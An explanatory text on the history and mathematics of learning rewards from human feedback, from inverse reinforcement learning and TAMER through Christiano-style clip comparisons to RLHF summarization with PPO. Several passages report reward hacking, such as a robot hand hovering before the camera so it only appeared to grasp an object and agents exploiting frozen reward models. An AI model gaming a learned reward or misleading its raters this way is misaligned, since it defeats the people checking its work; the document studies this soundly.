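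In a simple example, a system drifts away from its target at a speed equal to its error $x$, and a controller applies a correction $u = -kx$. Any $k$ above 1 stops the drift. If the cost at each moment is $q x^2 + u^2$, where $q \ge 0$ sets how much error matters relative to effort, the best controller has $k = 1 + \sqrt{1+q}$. An engineer who finds a controller with $k = 3$ can therefore infer that it is optimal for $q = 3$. A controller with $k = 1.5$ also stops the drift, but no value of $q$ makes it optimal, because the formula never gives less than 2. Kalman's general test uses the *return difference*, the gap between a signal sent into the feedback loop and what comes back. A stable controller is optimal if and only if the size of the return difference is at least 1 at every frequency, which in the example means $k \ge 2$.

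The inference gives a single answer here because only $q$ was unknown. *Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (2020) proves a similar uniqueness result, under mild conditions, for systems with random disturbances and one unknown penalty weight. When the whole reward function is unknown, far more answers are possible.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the set of all rewards for which a known policy is optimal in a Markov decision process, and derives three algorithms for choosing one. In most later work, the learner has to infer the reward from demonstrations alone, which may be noisy. Recovering a reward has an advantage over copying the actions, since the reward can guide behaviour in situations the demonstrator never met.

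A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. As Martin explains in a lecture on the method, Ng and Russell's first remedy was to favour rewards under which the observed action is much better than the next-best one. This rules out the zero reward, but it is a heuristic, and under a person's real goals the best action may be only slightly better than the next best.

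Subtler ambiguities remain, and researchers had already found an important one in work on *reward shaping*, which means adding extra rewards to speed up learning. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal, with an extra reward for progress, and it learned to ride in circles. If each metre towards the goal earns a point and each metre away loses none, a loop that goes three metres closer and three metres back earns three points every time.

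Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed which bonuses are safe. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a trajectory of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

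because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The first term fades in a long discounted run, and a designer can set it to zero in a task that ends. Every trajectory from the same start therefore loses the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$, and the best policy stays the best. Without discounting, the cyclist loses on the way back exactly what the way out earned. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of bonus which depends on the move will change the best policy in some environment.

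This helps a designer, but it also means that an observer cannot tell a reward from a shaped version of it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) counts how much remains unknown when the agent's choices are partly random. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$, because the probabilities in each state sum to one, so $n$ numbers stay free. With 10 states and 4 actions, an observer who knew the policy exactly would still have 10 of the 40 numbers undetermined. RLHF has the same gap. Each prompt is a state, and its free number is the constant $c(x)$, which comparisons between responses to the same prompt also leave undetermined. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general spaces of states and actions, and adds that the reward can be anything in situations the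 demonstrator never reaches.

Shaping wouldn't mislead a robot, since a shaped reward has the same best policies in every environment. Other rewards can fit the behaviour in one environment but lead to the wrong behaviour in another. Someone who walks to work through a park may enjoy the park or may just be taking the shortest way, and an observer can't tell which until the shortest way no longer goes through the park. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) discusses combining several sources of data and cites work that reduced this ambiguity by observing behaviour across multiple tasks.

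### The maximum-entropy answer

Zero fits everything only because an optimal agent may break ties however it likes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the optimal agent with one that usually, but not always, takes good paths. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a path $\zeta$ is

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

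Here $f_\zeta$ lists the features of the path, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, $\theta$ gives each feature a weight, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Many distributions over paths have the same average features as the demonstrations. This one has the highest *entropy*, meaning it is the most spread out, so it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages. Zero weights now predict that every path is equally likely, which is false for any driver with regular habits.

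With only two paths, the formula reduces to the logistic function of the difference between their rewards, which is the Bradley–Terry model with paths in place of responses. Fitting adjusts the weights until the model's expected features match those in the demonstrations, much as Zermelo's method matches predicted wins to actual ones.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the route the driver took. Choosing the fastest route from estimated speeds gave 72.4 percent, and the next-best method gave 77.7. Learning the drivers' preferences helped, but the better learning methods performed about equally on this measure.

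Taxi drivers are unusually good demonstrators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists problems with learning from other demonstrators. The learner struggles to do better than its demonstrator, and people often don't act as they would want a machine to act. For example, a driver who speeds may still want a cautious robot taxi.

### TAMER

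TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement; Knox and Stone, 2008) asks less of the person, who watches the agent act and presses one key to approve or another to disapprove. The agent does not learn from the game's own score. Instead, a model $\hat{H}(s,a)$ learns to predict the person's signal for action $a$ in state $s$, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. Once the model is good enough, the person can stop giving feedback.

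The first test was Tetris, in which falling pieces pile up on a board and a row disappears once it is full. The agent chose where each piece would land. The model described a landing by how it would change 22 features of the board, such as the heights of the columns and the number of covered holes, and its prediction was a weighted sum of those changes. After each signal $h$, every weight moved by

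$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,\big(h - \hat{H}(s,a)\big)\,\Delta f_i$$

where $\Delta f_i$ is the change in feature $i$ and $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose the model predicts 0 for a landing that creates two holes, and the rater disapproves, which counts as −1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight on holes falls by 0.2. From then on, the model predicts 0.4 less for any landing that creates two holes, anywhere on the board, so the rater doesn't have to object to each one separately. If the rater presses nothing, the model doesn't change, since the rater may have stopped paying attention or be happy with the play.

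TAMER doesn't use the Bellman equation, and its agent never adds up future rewards. Knox and Stone assume that the rater thinks ahead and disapproves of a bad landing at once, long before it loses the game. The agent therefore accounts for future consequences only as far as the rater can foresee them. The rater also steers the agent's exploration, because enough disapproval of an action lowers its predicted rating below that of some alternative, which the agent then tries.

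Five people with a background in artificial intelligence and four with none in computer science trained Knox and Stone's Tetris agents. They did two practice runs, and the results come from a third, which took about 15 minutes according to their instructions. By its third game, the average agent cleared about 66 lines.

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Peak lines per game | Games to reach peak |
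|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned far faster than methods that relied on the game's score, but two of those methods eventually played thousands of times better. Most raters stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Knox and Stone suspect that the small, fixed-size updates limited its progress, and add that a weighted sum of these features may be too simple to capture a rater's judgements. Measuring learning speed in games also favors TAMER a little, because a simulated game of Tetris takes very little computation, while TAMER needs a person's attention. The measure is fairer for a physical robot, which wears out or crashes while it learns.

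A second test dealt with feedback that arrives late. In Mountain Car, a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. It acts about every 150 milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to judge each action. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, assumed that a key press referred to an action taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, and divided the credit among the actions in that window. During the first five episodes, agents trained by 19 people did better, on average, than a standard algorithm tuned for 20 episodes of practice. After that the two were about level.

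### Praise that depends on the policy

TAMER treats a press of the approve key as a judgment of the action itself. But people who train animals reward an early, clumsy attempt at a trick and later expect more. Knox and Stone knew that raters' standards probably rise, so they chose a learning method in which new signals gradually override old ones. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which James MacGlashan and colleagues published in 2017, accounts for this rise in how it interprets feedback. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, TAMER interprets feedback as the value of an action under the best policy, whereas COACH interprets it as the action's advantage under the current one.

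Suppose a good action is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.5 and a bad one 0. A beginner's actions are worth 0.2 on average, so the mediocre action is an improvement and earns +0.3. Once the agent's average reaches 0.9, the same action earns −0.4. TAMER's model receives these as conflicting labels for one action. COACH treats both as correct and uses the feedback in place of the advantage in a policy gradient, $h\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. COACH also handles praise that fades, because once the agent reliably does the right thing, the advantage of doing it again is close to zero and no further change is needed. The right interpretation depends on whether the rater is grading the action or encouraging the learner, and a key press doesn't show which.

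### Comparisons before deep learning

Comparisons avoid much of this difficulty, because a rising standard affects both attempts equally. Kaufmann and colleagues trace *preference-based reinforcement learning* to two groups, led by Riad Akrour and Weiwei Cheng, that introduced it independently in 2011, a decade before the name RLHF appeared.

The early methods differed in what they compared. Akrour's group showed a person whole runs of a policy and asked whether the latest was better than the best so far. In a 2012 paper, Johannes Fürnkranz, Cheng and colleagues compared single actions. They simulated what followed from each action in the same state and ranked the outcomes. One of their test problems was the treatment of simulated cancer patients, where a ranking can put survival above death without anyone having to decide how many side effects are as bad as a death. They made these comparisons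 from the simulator's output, so the experiment needed no rater. Also in 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli asked for preferences between pairs of short trajectories, but their answers came from a simulated rater that followed the same statistical model the method used to learn. Their experiment shows that the method can recover a goal when its assumptions hold, but not how it would handle real people.

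The problems were also small. Christiano and colleagues (2017) describe Akrour's tasks as small discrete problems and continuous ones with four degrees of freedom. The methods could assume that a run's score was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, as Ziebart's method and the Tetris agents did. A few dozen comparisons can be enough to set a handful of weights. But a researcher first had to list every feature that might matter, which is much of the work that learning from people was supposed to avoid.

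## Robots and Atari agents trained from comparisons of short clips

The preference methods of 2011 and 2012 relied on features that researchers had listed in advance. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues, a joint team from OpenAI and DeepMind, did without such a list. Their reward model was a neural network that computed a reward from whatever the agent observed, which for an Atari video game meant the pixels on the screen. Training such a network takes much more data than fitting a handful of weights, so each comparison had to take less human effort. Christiano and colleagues therefore showed people clips of one to two seconds instead of the whole runs that Akrour's group had used. They collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times the human effort.

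### Three processes at once

Training consisted of three processes that ran asynchronously. In the first, the policy acted in its environment, and a policy-gradient algorithm adjusted it to increase the reward that the reward model predicted. The second cut pairs of clips from this experience and sent them to a rater, who picked the better clip, declared a tie or answered "can't tell". The third fitted the reward model to these answers and passed the new version back to the policy. Because the predicted reward kept changing as answers came in, Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods, which cope fairly well with such changes.

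The raters were mostly contractors. They read a sentence or two about the task, played the game for five minutes if it was an Atari game, and then took three to five seconds per comparison. In an Atari run, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, so the raters saw at most about half a percent of what the agent did.

The comparisons also had to be the agent's only information about the goal, so Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score on the screen. They hid the end of each episode too, because a robot whose run stops whenever it falls can learn from that alone that falling matters.

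### From clips to rewards

Let $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ be two clips, and let $o_t^i$ and $a_t^i$ be the observation and action at step $t$ of clip $i$. The reward model $\hat r$ gives every step a reward, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first clip is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

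This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the total reward of a clip as its score. Fitting minimizes the loss

$$\mathrm{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \big[\, \mu \log \hat P + (1 - \mu) \log (1 - \hat P) \,\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is now the set of comparisons and $\hat P$ is short for the probability above. The label $\mu$ is 1 if the rater chose the first clip, 0 for the second and 0.5 for a tie. Pairs marked "can't tell" drop out.

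Suppose the three steps of one clip have predicted rewards of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and those of another add up to 0. The totals differ by 1, so the model gives a 73 percent probability that a rater will choose the first clip. The loss is 0.31 if the rater agrees, 1.31 if the rater disagrees, and 0.81 for a tie. A single answer doesn't show which of the three steps the rater liked, but over many clips, the steps that repeatedly appear in preferred clips receive higher rewards.

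*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people judge clips by *regret*, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones available, rather than by summed reward. In the paper's example, two cars are near a brick wall. One speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. The other escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would prefer the second. In a small driving game, regret predicted real people's choices better than summed reward did, and it led to better policies.

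Christiano and colleagues probably reduced this problem by telling raters to choose the clip in which better things happen and to count only events they could see. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) later tested directly whether raters can be influenced in this way. Training raters brought their answers closer to whichever preference model the algorithm assumed, and in some settings rewording the question also did so.

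### Additions to the basic fit

Based on early experiments, Christiano and colleagues made several additions to this basic fit. They trained an *ensemble*, usually of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged the results. A neural network trained on only a few thousand comparisons can easily fit accidental patterns in the data. These patterns differ between resamples, so averaging reduces their effect. They also held back about 37 percent of the data from each model, and increased the penalty on large network weights whenever a model did much worse on the held-back data than on its training data.

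The second addition assumed that a rater answers at random 10 percent of the time, because people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Half of those random answers will be right by luck, so the adjusted probability is $0.9\hat P + 0.05$. The plain formula assigns almost no probability to a mistake when one clip is far better. If the clips' reward totals differ by 10, one wrong key press produces a loss of 10, and training will distort the model's rewards to reduce it. With the adjustment, the same mistake produces a loss of 3.

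Comparisons between clips don't determine the reward's zero point, so Christiano and colleagues normalized the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. This let them reuse reinforcement-learning settings that already worked for ordinary rewards.

Finally, the ensemble helped to choose which pairs of clips the raters compared. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, used each reward model to predict the rater's choice, and sent raters the pairs on which the predictions varied most. A rater's answer probably adds little information when the predictions already match.

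### Results on robots and games

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks. Each task had a standard reward function, which they hid from the agent and used to measure its performance. With 700 human comparisons, agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward. The researchers also used simulated raters, which always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, probably because the learned reward also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, which makes a task easier to learn.

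Feedback from real people was usually somewhat less useful than feedback from simulated raters, but it worked clearly better on Ant, a task in which a four-legged robot has to walk. This was partly because the instructions told people to make standing upright the first priority. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it didn't help as much.

Training on 5,500 human comparisons gave mixed results across seven Atari games. Agents trained on simulated comparisons came close to those trained on the true reward in Pong and BeamRider, with only 3,300 comparisons, but never caught up in Breakout or Space Invaders. Human comparisons often worked about as well as 40 percent fewer simulated ones. The worst result with human comparisons was in Qbert, in which the player hops between blocks to change their colour. The agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short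 clips of the game are hard to follow.

In Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained with human raters beat the same algorithm trained on the true score. Enduro is a racing game in which a beginner hardly ever overtakes another car by chance, and so hardly ever scores, but the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking. However, their agent only matched DQN, a different algorithm trained on the true score, so the raters had mostly made up for a weakness in the baseline. Christiano and colleagues also ran each task only once with human raters, which makes any single comparison of this kind shaky.

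The method was meant to teach behaviour that has no score. The researchers acted as raters and taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. They also taught a two-legged robot to run on one leg, and an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the team later spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip. The formula worked, so a backflip can be specified by hand, but the comparisons produced a more elegant one in less time.

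OpenAI's announcement also describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. More comparisons of the same footage would have rewarded this trick, because the raters preferred what they saw. The team added thick lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using simulated raters. The most important test collected all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same movements in endless rallies. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, explain that the agent goes on exploring after the feedback stops. It then reaches situations no rater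 has judged, and when the reward model's predictions for these are too high, the agent learns to seek them out. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback while the policy is training.

Clips were far more useful than single frames on the robotics tasks. Longer clips provided more information per comparison but less per frame. Raters needed some time to understand even a short clip, and beyond that, rating time grew in proportion to clip length. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clips for which this proportional growth held. They also tried fitting the reward model to each clip's true total reward instead of to comparisons. This worked much worse on the robotics tasks, probably because the totals varied so widely in size, and neither approach was consistently better on Atari.

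Choosing pairs by disagreement gave disappointing results and on some tasks did worse than choosing at random. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by much of the same team, dropped both the ensemble and the selection because random choice did just as well and was faster. Later results are slightly more favorable. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) found that disagreement beat random choice when training a simulated four-legged robot. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) chose pairs by a related measure of uncertainty and got a modest gain on a simulated running robot, much smaller than the gain from longer clips. However, *LEMUR* used simulated raters, which need no extra time to watch longer clips.

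The way disagreement is measured may be part of the trouble. Usually, each model predicts which clip a rater will prefer, and the system looks for pairs on which the predictions are split. Suppose three models put the chance that the rater prefers the first clip at 51, 49 and 51 percent. The predictions split two to one, but all three are close to 50 percent, so the rater's answer will reveal almost nothing about which model is right. Estimates of 95, 5 and 95 percent split the same way, but the answer will show that at least one model was badly wrong. *Information gain* distinguishes the two cases. It is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions, which is 0.65 bits in the second example and practically zero in the first. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared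 five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty on 12 simulated tasks. Information gain was the only selection rule with which all five did at least as well as random choice.

### Adding demonstrations

An agent can't learn much from comparisons about places it never reaches. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, keys and traps, an untrained agent almost never scores, so nearly every pair of clips is a tie. Ibarz and colleagues therefore started from three to nine recorded episodes of expert play per game. Their agent first imitated the expert, then trained on rewards from a model fitted to up to 6,800 comparisons. In some runs, they also paired clips of the agent's early play with expert clips and automatically labelled the expert clips as better.

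The agent made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye without demonstrations. Demonstrations also typically halved the human time it needed to reach a given level of performance. The table compares the average scores of agents that used demonstrations, automatic labels and simulated raters with those of agents that had the same demonstrations and the true score.

| Game | Expert | Learned reward | True score |
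|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agents in the last column had a large advantage because they received feedback at every step, instead of on less than 1 percent of steps. Hiding the ends of episodes partly explains the very low Seaquest score. The player commands a submarine that has to surface for air, and the agent gained more by staying down and shooting than it lost from the small penalty that replaced the end of the game.

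Agents trained on human comparisons did about as well as those trained on simulated ones in most games but clearly worse in three. In Montezuma's Revenge, raters marked down clips in which the character died, although dying doesn't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. Raters also made plain mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of their answers. The method allows for 10 percent random answers, but half of those would be right by chance, so it accounts for only 5 percent wrong ones.

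### Frozen reward models

Ibarz and colleagues also took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. This did not help significantly in any game, and the results were much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept climbing while the true score collapsed, because the agents had found loopholes in the reward models. This was an early case of the overoptimization that later experiments measured. With live feedback, the score sometimes dipped in the same way, but raters soon saw the new behaviour and marked it down.

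This is a harder test than the Pong one, because these reward models were trained on good play as well as bad. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) found a possible reason in experiments with a simulated running robot. The longer the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, the better it became and the worse its reward model was at training a new agent. Most of the original agent's clips showed good running, so the reward model had learned little about the clumsy movements every new agent starts with. In a small grid world, averaging five reward models removed the problem, because their mistaken high rewards in unvisited places partly cancelled out. Averaging may therefore have made the ensemble worth keeping even where it didn't help choose which clips to compare.

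Learned rewards sometimes pass this test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a flawed hand-written reward and corrects it with comparisons. New policies trained on the repaired rewards did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, though, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

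## Summaries of Reddit posts and the move to language models

Raters had sometimes rewarded Atari agents for the wrong thing, and this happened again when OpenAI moved from games to text. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid description. The other two were to summarize news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit, whose users often end a long post with a short version marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Raters picked the best of four outputs at a time, so they could judge more outputs for each article they read. The reward model followed Luce's rule for choices among several options.

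In the style tasks, raters preferred continuations from the model trained on 5,000 human choices to those from the original model 88 percent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 percent for description. Without the KL penalty, a policy trained on an automatic sentiment score wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

### Summarizers that copied

The summarization models, which used 60,000 labels, mostly learned to copy. They copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time on Reddit and 98 percent on news, though they did so selectively and nearly always skipped openings such as "hi" or "okay, so". Raters still preferred their summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time on Reddit and 84 percent on news, but liked those of a trivial program that copied the first three sentences even better.

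Copying is an easy way to be accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found that 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. The instructions told raters to penalize false statements and didn't mention copying, but this doesn't explain why raters also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the raters were judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. Raters can check a copied sentence very quickly, and some probably relied on that. Two researchers chose the same Reddit summary out of four about 61 percent of the time, while a researcher and a rater agreed only 38 or 46 percent of the time (the paper gives both figures). Random choices would agree 25 percent of the time.

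This was hard to catch because raters judged the current policy's outputs while it trained. By the time anyone identified a careless rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. Fresh labels did help with summaries, as they had in Pong, so Ziegler and colleagues proposed a compromise of collecting a large batch of labels, training the policy with the reward model frozen, and then collecting another batch on the new policy's outputs.

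One of their bugs, now a well-known cautionary tale, came from a code change that reversed the sign of the reward during work on the cheerful continuations. This would normally produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the two errors apparently cancelled out for the penalty. The policy was therefore trained to produce the worst-rated text while still writing natural English. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even after innocent openings. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the run had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to halt training, similar to the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line.

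### Training the raters

Stiennon and colleagues, mostly the same team, tried again in 2020 with GPT-3-style models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They kept 123,169 Reddit posts whose authors had written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Roughly two-thirds were about relationships.

The researchers collected labels in batches and put far more effort into working with the raters. Raters received paid training that showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They earned an hourly wage instead of a fee per comparison, which removed one reason to rush. They could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers dismissed the weakest raters. Before reading a post, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post.

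The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons. On a subset that the researchers also judged, raters agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time (±4 points). Given these margins of error, the figures suggest that a rater's choice predicted a researcher's about as well as another researcher's choice did. When researchers discussed a comparison, their agreement rose to about 95 percent, probably because much of the disagreement came from details that one person had missed.

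The new models didn't drift towards copying. The raters may not be the only reason, even though the number of labels had hardly changed, because Stiennon and colleagues also started from a model that had already learned to imitate human summaries. In the 2019 experiments, that step alone had cut whole-sentence copying on Reddit from 71 to 6 percent. The resulting summaries were often false, though, and the 2019 raters liked them less than the copied ones.

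### The reward model

Stiennon and colleagues built the reward model from the supervised summarizer. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, 2,048 of them in the 1.3-billion-parameter version, and normally uses them to predict the next token. The reward model has a new output layer that instead takes a weighted sum of these numbers and returns a single score, $r_\phi(x, y)$, for post $x$ and summary $y$. This layer's weights start out random, while the rest of the network starts with the summarizer's trained weights.

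If a rater preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is the Bradley–Terry one:

$$\mathrm{loss}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

If the model scores two summaries 1.2 and 0.4, it gives the first a 69 percent chance of being the rater's choice. Training then moves the scores slightly further apart if the rater chose the first summary, and pushes them the other way more than twice as strongly if the rater chose the second. After training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted all scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

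Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the whole system with openly available models and documented details missing from the original description. The reward model produces a number at every token, but training uses only the one at the end-of-text marker. The numbers at other positions are almost always negative and are not meaningful scores. A summary that never reaches the end marker therefore has no valid score, so Huang and colleagues gave it a fixed score of −1.

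The larger reward model scored a correct summary above one that swapped the people's roles about 97 percent of the time. It was also biased towards longer summaries. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only about two-thirds of the time, while people preferred it three-quarters of the time. On a forum where people tell embarrassing stories, the smaller model usually gave a summary a higher score when "What should I do?" was added to the end, although the posters weren't asking for advice.

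### PPO, step by step

A basic policy gradient method takes one step per batch of samples and then discards the batch, which is wasteful when a large model has to generate every sample. Reusing the batch is risky because the first step changes the policy, so the samples no longer come from the current one. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which is designed to make several passes over each batch without severely degrading the policy.

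**Sampling.** The policy writes a summary for each post in a batch (512 posts for the smaller model), and the program records the probability of every token. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ denotes this version of the policy.

**Rewards.** The KL penalty enters here, split into one charge per token, and the reward model's score arrives with the last token. Take a summary of four tokens that scores 1.5, with $\beta = 0.05$, the value Stiennon and colleagues used:

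| Token | Policy | Reference | Log of the ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 | −0.035 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.69 | +0.035 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.10 | −0.055 |
| 4 (end) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.5 − 0.024 = 1.476 |

The rewards add up to 1.42, so the penalty lowers this summary's total by 0.08. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy was about 18 nats from the reference, and at that distance the penalty averaged 0.9 per summary.

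A value network predicts, before each token, how much reward is still to come. Ziegler and colleagues had it share parameters with the policy, but early corrections to the value predictions can then damage the policy's ability to produce language. Stiennon and colleagues used a separate network that started as a copy of the reward model, and training reached higher rewards.

**Advantages.** Comparing successive predictions gives a running verdict on each token:

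$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the token's reward, $V(s_t)$ is the prediction before the token and $V(s_{t+1})$ the prediction after it. The discount factor is 1, so it drops out. If the prediction was 1.2 before token 2 and 0.7 after it, then $\delta_2 = 0.035 + 0.7 - 1.2 = -0.47$, and the token looks like a mistake. But the value network may be wrong, and this summary did well in the end. *Generalized advantage estimation*, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated robots, blends the two kinds of evidence:

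$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage depends entirely on the value network's next prediction. With $\lambda = 1$, it equals the reward that followed minus the network's prediction, an estimate that is right on average but noisy. Stiennon and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.95$.

| Token | Prediction before it | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
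|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −0.47 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 4 (end) | 1.1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

At 0.95, token 2 gets less credit than its neighbours but no blame.

**Clipping.** As the policy changes, the program tracks each token's *probability ratio*, its new probability divided by its recorded one:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

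PPO then maximizes the average over tokens of

$$\min\Big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\Big)$$

where the clip function replaces anything below $1-\epsilon$ or above $1+\epsilon$ with that limit, and $\epsilon$ is usually 0.2. Token 1 had a probability of 0.40 and an advantage of 0.36. When its probability reaches 0.46, the ratio is 1.15, the expression equals 0.41, and raising the probability still pays. At 0.52 the ratio is 1.3. The unclipped product is 0.47, but the clipped one is only 0.43, and the minimum picks the clipped one. That number no longer depends on the policy, so its gradient is zero and token 1 stops pushing its own probability up. The push ends at 0.48. (Updates for other tokens can still carry it further, because all tokens share the same parameters.)

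The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. Suppose a token has an advantage of −0.5, but its ratio has risen to 1.3 as a side effect of other updates. The unclipped product is −0.65 and the clipped one is −0.60. The minimum is the unclipped value, which still has a gradient, so training can bring the ratio back down.

Stiennon and colleagues made four passes over each batch of summaries, then sampled new ones from the updated policy. A full run used a million summaries, or about 2,000 batches for the smaller model. They trained the value network at the same time, minimizing the squared error of its reward predictions.

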